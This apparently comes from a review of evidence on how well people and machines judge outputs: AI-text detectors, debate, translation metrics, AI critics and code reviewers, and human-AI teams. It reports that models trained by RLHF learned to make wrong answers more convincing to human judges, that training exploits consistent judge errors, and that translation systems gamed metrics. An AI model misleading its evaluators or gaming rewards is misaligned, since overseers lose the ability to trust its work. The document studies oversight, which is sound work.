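Epoch AI, a research group, tested detectors on newer models in June 2026. Pangram, GPTZero and a third product, Originality.ai, missed at most 1% of the passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt. When the models imitated a real author's style after reading five of that author's passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%, including 10% of the fiction.

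Other researchers trust detectors less. FICS (2026), a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, reports that a simple change to the language model made commercial detectors almost useless, and one of its professors argues that they aren't reliable enough to decide cases where careers are at stake. Detectors can also do worse on text from a new model, as one of Russell's experts did. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) describes a detector that caught 99.6% of answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 82.7% in a harder test with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

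None of these 2026 tests of machines included human readers, so we don't know whether the latest models would beat a panel like Russell's. A skilled person can still do well. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions to research papers, some original and some by Claude. But machine judges have a growing practical advantage. A company can train a detector on millions of labelled texts, update it when a new model appears and run it all day, while five expert readers cost Russell and colleagues about $10 per article.

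### What training has done for other judges

Employers have long tried to train managers to rate their staff more accurately. In *frame-of-reference training*, the trainer uses examples of behaviour to explain each point on the rating scale. The managers then practise on descriptions or recordings of people at work and compare their ratings with those of experts. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt estimated in 1994 that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. In an updated review in 2012, Sylvia Roch and colleagues estimated the improvement at 0.50 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen trained rater will be more accurate than an untrained one about 64% of the time. Among Spengler's clinicians, a more experienced clinician was more accurate than a less experienced one only 53% of the time.

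Researchers usually treat the experts' ratings as the correct ones, however, so managers may learn the experts' biases too. They also tend to test people soon after the training, so its long-term value is less certain. There is little reason to expect the training to transfer to other kinds of work, because it teaches a standard for judging one particular kind.

The evidence on *person perception* (judging other people's emotions, traits or intentions) is also fairly positive. A 2012 meta-analysis by Danielle Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues found that training made people more accurate on average, and that practice and feedback helped more than instruction alone. But a 2016 meta-analysis of lie-detection training by Valerie Hauch and colleagues found only small effects from feedback. Across 30 studies, training of all kinds improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, and the most useful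 kind taught people to look at the content of what somebody said. The difference may be because liars give few reliable clues. As with the managers, most of this research tests people immediately on material like that used in training, so there is little evidence that the skill lasts or transfers.

Training in forecasting has the best record for lasting effects. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock co-led, recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Some took a course of less than an hour, with advice such as starting from how often similar things have happened before. The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better,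 and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years, enough to bring a score of 0.20 down to between 0.18 and 0.19.

This is a modest gain, but it came from very little training and applied to questions on many subjects. Irving and Askell (2019) note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the course still helped people one to two years later. The project also identified "superforecasters", volunteers who did much better than their peers year after year. They improved with practice and did better still in teams.

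### Superjudges and the missing answers

Irving and Askell propose a similar search for "superjudges", people who are exceptionally good at judging what AI systems tell them. These people would pick the winner of a *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. Suppose you ask where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. You may not have thought of either point, but you can follow the exchange and check the facts.

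Developers would train the systems to win, so the systems would learn to make whatever arguments the judge rewards. A good judge rewards true and relevant points, but a judge with a strong prejudice may reward whatever confirms it. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate would make judges above some threshold of ability more accurate, but would amplify the errors of those below it.

Majority voting has a threshold of this sort. If 101 people are each right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, that falls to about 16%. In debate, nobody knows where the threshold lies or whether ordinary people are above it. Irving and Askell call the idea an intuition, and say the threshold could vary widely between questions or be a large grey area instead of a sharp line.

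Irving and Askell's trials show how a judge can fail without being prejudiced. In an informal debate between two people about theoretical computer science, the judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and sided with the debater who was lying. The honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they never noticed it. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in a second debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

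Researchers need questions with known answers to train superjudges, or even to recognise them. But Irving and Askell point out that if developers had the answers to the questions they care about, they could train an AI system on those answers directly. Developers would want debate for questions that nobody can otherwise settle, where no one can tell a judge that she was wrong. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't, then moving gradually to harder ones.

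This plan assumes that skill carries over from questions with known answers to questions without them, and there is little evidence that it does. Forecasting skill carried over from one subject to another, but the task was still forecasting. Most of Russell's experts could still identify text written by o1-pro, but one couldn't, and finding out which one required the answer key. Without a key, a developer might pick the judges who agree most with everyone else. Among the Czech readers, that could have favoured people who assumed the easier passage was the human one.

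Skill at spotting machine-written text may not carry over to judging its quality. Knowing who wrote a text shows whether a guess about its authorship was right, but not which of two texts is more accurate or useful. An expert could recognize an article as machine-written because it lists everything in threes and still miss a false claim in it.

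## Grading translations

A translation can read well and still get the original wrong, so a professional grader has to compare the two texts and look for mistakes. The most detailed method in wide use is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). The grader, known in this field as an annotator, highlights the faulty words, picks a category such as omission, grammar or punctuation, and decides how serious the error is. A major error changes the meaning enough to confuse or mislead a reader, while a minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives the standard penalties as 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so a flawless translation scores 0.

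Suppose a German pharmacy puts up a notice that means "The pharmacy is not open on Monday. For further information, please call us." A machine translates it as "The pharmacy is open on Monday. For further informations, please call to us." The missing "not" is a major error, while "informations" and "call to us" are minor ones, so the translation gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points. A second annotator reads the smooth first sentence too quickly, overlooks the missing word, and gives the translation 2 points.

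Suppose another machine produces "On Monday is the pharmacy closed. For further informations, please call to us." Both annotators give it 3 points for three minor errors. The first annotator prefers this translation to the first one (3 points against 7), but the second annotator prefers the first one (2 against 3), even though it would send customers to a closed pharmacy. Averaging the two annotators' scores gives the first translation 4.5 points and the second 3, which correctly ranks the first as worse.

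Developers who want to know which translation system is better overall can average scores over hundreds of passages, which cancels out many such grading errors. These errors matter more when someone has to judge a single translation.

A quicker method, *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), leaves out the categories. Annotators mark the errors and their severity, then give the translation a score from 0 to 100.

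### People and metrics in one ranking

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people grade the output of many translation systems, and research teams enter programs, called metrics, designed to reproduce those grades. Older metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Others, such as MetricX, are language models trained on earlier human grades. There are also LLM judges, such as GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that tells GPT-4 to mark errors in the MQM style.

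Researchers had long ranked metrics by their agreement with annotators, but had rarely included people in the same ranking. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did so for seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*. They used one group's MQM marks as the reference and ranked the remaining annotators alongside the metrics. They kept only passages that completely separate groups had graded, because having the same person on both sides would have inflated human agreement. This left between 145 and 1,065 passages per test set.

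They used two measures. The system-level measure shows whether an evaluator, human or machine, puts translation systems in the right order and with the right degree of confidence. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives a p-value, which is close to 0 if the scores clearly favour the first system and close to 1 if they clearly favour the second. The evaluator's credit for the pair is

1 − |p(reference) − p(evaluator)|.

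If p is 0.02 on the reference annotators' scores and 0.10 on a metric's scores, the metric gets a credit of 0.92. If the metric's scores had strongly favoured the other system, with a p of 0.90, the credit would have been 0.12. The evaluator's final score is its average credit over all pairs.

The sentence-level measure compares two translations of the same passage. The evaluator gets a point if it agrees with the reference about which translation is better, or agrees that they are equally good. The two annotators of the pharmacy notice would get no point for that pair. Metrics whose scores have many decimal places almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so each evaluator has a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.

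The results for translation from Chinese to English show how much the metrics improved:

| Evaluator | System level | Sentence level |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: one group of annotators | 88% | 56% |
| 2020: another group | 92% | 53% |
| 2020: BLEURT-0.2, a trained metric | 73% | 51% |
| 2023: one group of annotators | 96% | 52% |
| 2023: another group | 95% | 53% |
| 2023: GEMBA-MQM, using GPT-4 | 93% | 53% |
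| 2023: XCOMET-Ensemble, a trained metric | 91% | 55% |

In 2020 both groups of annotators beat the metric on both measures. By 2023 GEMBA-MQM was statistically tied with human annotators at the system level, and XCOMET-Ensemble beat them at the sentence level. On the 2024 English-to-Spanish test, two metrics scored 86% at the system level and the annotators scored 80%. However, these annotators used ESA, while the reference came from MQM. Proietti and colleagues got similar results when they used other groups of annotators as the reference.

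They still don't conclude that the metrics are as good as people. People ranked much lower on the sentence-level measure than on the system-level one, but the sentence-level measure may favour machines because of how it handles ties. Earlier research found that it favours evaluators who score on a continuous scale, where a threshold can fall almost anywhere, while human scores move in steps.

Some of the human grading may also have been poor. On the 2023 English-to-German test, most of the human evaluators fell into the same statistical group as BLEU, which only matches words. This was the smallest test, with 145 passages, so the result may be partly due to chance.

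The tests were probably too easy as well. One metric in the 2024 ranking scores translations without using the original text, so it can measure fluency but can't check whether a translation gives the right closing day for a pharmacy. It still tied with the human annotators at the system level and beat them at the sentence level. The translations in this test may therefore have differed mainly in small points of style, in which case the results would be weak evidence of whether humans or metrics are better at catching serious mistakes.

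A metric can also rank highly because it has learned the habits of the people who supplied the reference. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that, much like the copy of Ann, reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers deliberately fitted it to the raters. But a judge with less noise than a person would also outrank people here, as the flawless judge did. GEMBA-MQM's results make this second explanation somewhat more plausible, because its developers only gave GPT-4 instructions and didn't train it on annotators' marks. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, especially when professionals agree on only about half of the sentence-level comparisons.

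### What models miss

In October 2026, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple published a much broader comparison. They had four language models grade translations of web pages in 70 language pairs, along with material from WMT. At least two people had independently graded each text. The researchers measured how well the people agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, then replaced each person in turn with a model and measured agreement again.

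On the web pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than people in 3 pairs and worse in 55. Even Gemini usually did worse than people at matching ESA scores. Across 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, it was significantly worse in 20 and significantly better in 8.

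Gemini's 25 successes on the web pages are less impressive than they sound because 20 were in language pairs that didn't include English, where human agreement was particularly low. In nearly all language pairs, alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, human agreement was negative or close to zero. Gemini agreed with one round of human grading in these languages far better than with the other, so Almaghout and colleagues suspected a problem with one of the rounds. A model could help a project manager find such problems even if it isn't good enough to replace the annotators.

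The models had the most trouble with minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared the marked passages using the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of an annotator's marks that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's marks that the annotator found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an annotator marks 10 errors and 5 of them match the 20 in the reference, the annotator has a precision of 50%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 33%. On the WMT texts from 2023, people matched one another's major errors with an F1 of 45%, while the models' F1 against people was 31% to 43%. For minor errors, people reached 33% and the models only 12% to 17%. As translation systems improve, minor errors account for more of the difference between them, so the models' weakness on minor errors will matter more.

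Human annotators were clearly better judges than models in one of the few cases where we can tell which were right. WMT's 2025 instructions required a score of zero for any translation in the wrong language or dialect. About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators noticed and gave them zero, and their agreement was above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate, and their agreement with people was below zero.

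All four models were well behind the best models of late 2026. Almaghout and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in two of them, limited it in a third, and used only one prompt per task. Newer models may do considerably better, although adding sample gradings to the prompt (few-shot examples) didn't improve these models.

### Finding the exact words

The 2025 WMT contest asked entrants to mark the exact words that were wrong in a translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) scored the marks character by character, giving half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity. All the entrants used language models, and the three main entries averaged F1 scores of 9% to 13%. A second human annotator, scored against the first, averaged 47%.

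Human scores range from 12% for Japanese to 93% for Maasai. In Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, many translations were in the wrong dialect, language or script, and in Maasai many were wrong from beginning to end. Two people who each highlight a whole passage will agree almost perfectly about where the error is. Without these four languages, the human average falls to about 27%, while GemSpanEval, the best entry overall, averages about 10%. People are still well ahead on average, but only slightly ahead in Japanese and Chinese, where the second annotator scored 12% in both and one of the entries scored 10% and 9% respectively.

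Another analysis by Lavie and colleagues shows the same dependence on language. They tested how well evaluators could identify disastrous translations, those the first annotator scored below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, the second annotator had an F1 of 86% and Claude 4 had 73%. Claude 4 was slightly ahead in Icelandic (49% to 46%) and Russian (16% to 13%). People's advantage in this test came mostly from noticing that a translation was in the wrong dialect, language or script.

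The organisers chose difficult source texts in 2025, which addresses one of Proietti and colleagues' objections to the earlier tests. GPT-4.1, given only a prompt, was among the best at ranking whole translation systems, with a score of 0.85. On single passages it scored only 0.49, below the 0.55 of chrF, a simple formula that compares letter sequences with a reference translation. chrF had the reference translation and GPT-4.1 did not, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the result suggests that a model can be good at telling which of two systems is better and still judge individual translations unreliably. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the old formulas did and say the result needs further analysis.

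Lavie and colleagues also found signs that translation systems had learned to score well on particular metrics. Some developers use a metric's scores to train their systems, just as chatbot developers use a reward model's. When they left out the systems that might have been trained this way, the score of COMET-22, a popular metric, rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while GPT-4.1's score hardly changed. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

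For 2026, WMT (2026) added a more practical task, in which entrants must identify error-free translations that a company could publish unchecked. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry designed to do this quickly and at very low cost. The correct answers come from human annotators, so their disagreements will limit what the scores can show. Almaghout and colleagues compared two people's judgements of which passages were error-free and found an F1 of 47% on the 2025 WMT texts and only 18% on the web pages. In a passage of several paragraphs, one annotator would nearly always mark something that another would let pass.

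### A second look at the marks

Human annotations get noticeably better when someone checks them, even if it is the original annotator. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators mark errors in Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations. The translators then revised existing marks without being told whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a machine's.

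Translators who revised their own marks left more than 80% of them unchanged, but they also found new errors, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. They presumably had the skill to find these errors the first time but overlooked them. When they revised a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% of them and added another 55% to 59%.

More marks aren't necessarily better marks, and Riley and colleagues had no answer key, so they tested whether revision made separate people agree more. For English to German, two people who had each marked a text once agreed on about 57% of sentence-level comparisons. After one person revised her own marks, they matched marks that two other people had produced together on about 65% of comparisons. For Chinese to English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%. The two sides never saw each other's marks, so copying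 can't explain the increase. However, revision would not remove a bias that both sides shared.

One cheaper way to make annotators more consistent is to have them mark two translations of the same text side by side. In research by Yixiao Song and others, cited by Almaghout and colleagues, this increased annotators' agreement on which translation was better and helped them recognise when two were equally good. A missing "not", for example, is easier to spot next to a translation that includes it.

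A machine can also make the first set of marks. Riley and colleagues tried this with GEMBA-MQM and with a version of Gemini trained on earlier MQM data. The machines marked far fewer errors than people did on their own, so the translators had a lot to add. The translators also deleted more than a quarter of the machine's marks on average and changed about as many. The corrected marks were closer to the twice-checked human marks than those from a single human pass in every comparison but one, which was a tie. Working this way took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

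Vilém Zouhar, Tom Kocmi and Mrinmaya Sachan reported larger gains with ESA in 2025. According to Almaghout and colleagues, annotators who started from machine-marked errors marked 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 without help. The same work cut the annotation budget by 24% by skipping passages in which the machine found no errors. Some of the extra marks may be false alarms that the annotators accepted, and nobody would catch a major error in a wrongly skipped passage.

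Riley and colleagues measured how often translators accept false error marks. In one document per language pair, they picked random words that no annotator had marked, labelled them as major errors, and mixed these with real marks. The translators left 13% of the false errors untouched for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few very trusting translators raised these averages, including one who kept 79%. The median translator kept 9% for Chinese to English and 14% for English to German.

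Each false major error that an annotator leaves in adds 5 points, almost as much as all the errors in the pharmacy notice. The test may also understate the danger, because a machine's mistaken suggestions will usually be more plausible than labels on random words. A manager could plant a few false errors in routine work to find annotators who accept suggestions too readily.

Even careful annotators will accept some of a machine's questionable suggestions. If their marks are then used as the standard for testing machines, that machine and similar models will score too well. The same may happen with labels from crowd workers who used a chatbot. For test sets, Riley and colleagues recommend marks made by people and then revised by the same people or others.

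## Finding faults in persuasive answers and code

Translators who checked error marks accepted some false ones, even when researchers had put them on random words. Judges face a harder task when a developer has trained a model to win their approval, as in RLHF, because the training can lead the model to give more of the wrong answers that judges approve.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

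Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now old. One chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve puzzles. The output of both could be checked, because several people with no time limit had settled the right answers to the questions, and each puzzle came with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

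The researchers had people judge answers and programs that each model wrote before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

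| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong work approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct after training. The last row covers only items that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on answers both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from after training. In one condition they misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. They might have done better with an hour per item, but Wen and colleagues didn't test that.

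There is now good reason to doubt how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, checked the code and found that the reward models had scored answers without seeing the passage. The question-answering model saw only the start of each passage, and in about 87% of cases this wasn't enough to work out the right answer, so it could learn to sound convincing without learning to answer correctly.

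Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned to do little better than guess, so the missing text was probably the main obstacle. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two set-ups, but they found that about a third of the programming puzzles had also been cut short.

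The human evaluators did have the passages, and they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment is therefore still evidence that training with a reward model that can't check the truth can make wrong work more convincing, even to people who could check it. But it is a poor guide to how large the effect is when the reward model has the material it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products whose developers optimised for users' feedback.

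### Why training finds a judge's errors

Suppose a model can't solve a question and gives ten different wrong answers equally often. A judge rejects nine of them but always accepts the tenth. At first the judge is right 90% of the time.

Whenever the model gives the tenth answer, it receives a reward, and training makes that answer a little more likely. The other nine get no reward and become rarer. After enough rounds, the model gives the tenth answer almost every time. The judge still misjudges only that answer, but its accuracy on this question falls from 90% to nearly zero because it now sees few others.

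If the model sometimes finds the right answer and the judge accepts it, that answer earns the same reward as the tenth answer. Training therefore doesn't favour the right answer, and the model may end up giving whichever of the two it gave more often at the start.

Training can exploit the mistake only if it is also consistent, as when labellers share a bias. If labellers accept all ten wrong answers equally often because they are tired or distracted, no answer is rewarded more than the others. Over many examples, training then has nothing to learn from these mistakes, so they do limited harm.

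The same argument applies to machine judges, since one that always accepts the tenth answer will produce the same result. Consistency made Goldberg's formulas more accurate than his psychologists, but it is a drawback here because a machine reliably repeats its errors and a developer can have it score millions of answers. A more accurate machine judge makes fewer errors, but training will still favour any bad answers it accepts.

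Wen and colleagues rewarded programs using a two-test check, which served as a fixed machine judge. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The full set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would therefore have picked the two-test check over the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

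One precaution is to use different judges for training and for checking the results, as translation researchers recommend for their metrics. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give similar advice based on their work on OpenAI's code reviewer. They warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy one checker may pick up habits that make its work harder to review later. A different judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, which is doubtful when both judges come from the same underlying model.

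### Critics that point out flaws

A machine can point out possible faults and leave the verdict to a person. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this at OpenAI with summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to write some summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and to record what it was. Other labellers, with no time limit, then listed every fault they could find in each summary. Some of them saw up to eight criticisms written by a model.

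Labellers with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones to be valid, so the assisted labellers didn't find more flaws simply by accepting a lot of bad suggestions. On average, though, the model's criticisms were less helpful than human-written ones.

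Two years later, OpenAI ran a similar test on code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the programs. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write such reviews, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

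The contractors spent 50 minutes on each review, so haste is an unlikely explanation for their results. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't always know the software libraries involved. They add that some people could surely beat the models. The test therefore compares machines with the reviewers OpenAI employed, and doesn't show where human accuracy levels off. CriticGPT had also trained on planted bugs of the same sort, so the success of ordinary ChatGPT is more informative. But OpenAI also made the test harder for the models by asking the contractors to plant bugs that a model critic would sometimes miss.

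The models also reported far more non-existent bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and the critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. On bugs that labellers had found in ordinary work, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Their reviews had fewer of these false alarms than the model's, but more than those of unaided contractors. In OpenAI's summary of the work, McAleese and Trębacz acknowledge that invented bugs sometimes led people to label code wrongly.

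CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second labellers who saw no criticism gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped people notice faults, because the first group included only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some of its criticisms may have misled people.

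### Code review against known defects

Programmers now use AI reviewers every day. A reviewer that comments on everything will catch more bugs, but people may stop reading it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 20% it is worth 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should leave it out, even though one in five such comments points to a real bug.

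OpenAI tuned its reviewer with this trade-off in mind, accepting that it would miss more bugs. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments overall, and to 46% of its comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the same underlying model. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of them in the agent's code than in human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, but are watching for a decline.

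The share of comments that people act on can't show how many bugs a reviewer misses. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CR-Bench-v2*. They took 174 bugs that programmers had fixed in public Python projects, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and had AI reviewers examine that change. The best systems found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the serious ones. Every model found more when it criticised and revised its own review.

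Google's commercial code reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A programmer who read only the comments could easily think it was a good reviewer. These figures are approximate because language models decided whether each comment was useful and whether it matched the known bug. Pereira and colleagues checked one of these models against people, and it agreed with the majority of three experts on 72% of comments.

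Stronger models were available by the time that test appeared. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a tool for building websites. Every change had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of the labels. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

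| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even at the best setting, the models accepted nearly half of the wrong changes. They rejected good work in only 27 of 315 reviews, so a rejection was much more informative than an acceptance. About half of the changes they accepted were wrong, partly because Shen and colleagues had deliberately included so many wrong ones.

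Failing a test is an imperfect sign that a change is wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failed test may require something that wasn't in the original request, so a reasonable reviewer might disagree with the test about some of the "missed" faults. Without these 32, the results no longer establish that higher effort helps.

Machines also have difficulty with faults that emerge gradually. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed many defects whose evidence was spread over several rounds of comments and revisions.

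None of these three tests had people review the same code as the machines. The bugs that Pereira and colleagues used had all entered their projects, so whatever human review took place had failed to stop them. The results suggest that machines can find some faults that people overlooked, but we can't tell from them whether machines or people would find more in new code. Machine review is much cheaper, though. A review by Opus 5.5 cost about 9 cents on average, so a company could afford one for every change, even if it caught only some of the faults.

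### When people and machines do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI frequently do worse than one of them working alone, although a team could in principle beat both if people and machines miss different faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites the meta-analysis and notes that teams are more likely to gain when people alone are better at the task than the AI.

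Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to benefit from human judgement even when the AI is better overall. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful human raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web matched these marks 87.7% of the time. Individual online workers matched them 75.1% of the time on average, and the workers' majority vote matched them 80.6% of the time.

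Jain and colleagues had the AI judge each sentence many times and used the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence. They gave people the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest and left the rest to the AI. On those 280, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Because they made up 14.6% of all the sentences, this 10.8-point difference raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

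They then showed people some of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations from the web worked better, because people improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, although some of the people had by then practised on similar sentences, which may account for part of the gain.

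In a later round, the workers' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so they had clearly not been at a plateau the first time. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the workers less accurate. A test of whether AI assistance works can therefore go out of date when either the people or the AI improves.

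Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, in which people saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. On the 280 difficult sentences, people with the debate did not score significantly higher than the 69.3% that individuals scored without help, and they scored significantly lower than the 73.3% that people scored with the searches and quotations. Jain and colleagues interpret earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Many of those experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, so a debater could help by quoting the story. In the fact-checking test, people could already search the web themselves. Each debate was also a single exchange, so longer debates might still help.

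Jain also took part in two studies in 2026 that covered more kinds of task, where the success proved hard to repeat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested reading, factual questions, difficult science problems and detecting deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the human majority 49.9%. Combining their answers according to confidence gave 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was little help in finding those items because it was often just as high when the AI was wrong.

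Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 items on which both people and AI make plenty of mistakes, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them and a panel of three people on 62.5%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore score

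65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

The methods that Shi and colleagues tried fell far short of this. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two judges alone.

Assistance also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet, with reasons, they were right on only 20.6%. Their accuracy rose on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss that people had become much less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues did not run a controlled trial, so other differences between the groups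 may have contributed. But people with Sonnet's suggestions also did worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, where mistakes could do the most harm. They recognised 81.2% of these plans, compared with 89.7% for people working alone.

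## Rating chat and medical answers, and models that grade themselves

If two chatbots each write a travel blog post and neither makes a factual mistake, the better post is more or less the one readers prefer, because nobody can run a post to test it as they would a program. Researchers who study judges of chat answers therefore mostly use human opinion as their standard, which makes it hard to show that any judge is better than people.

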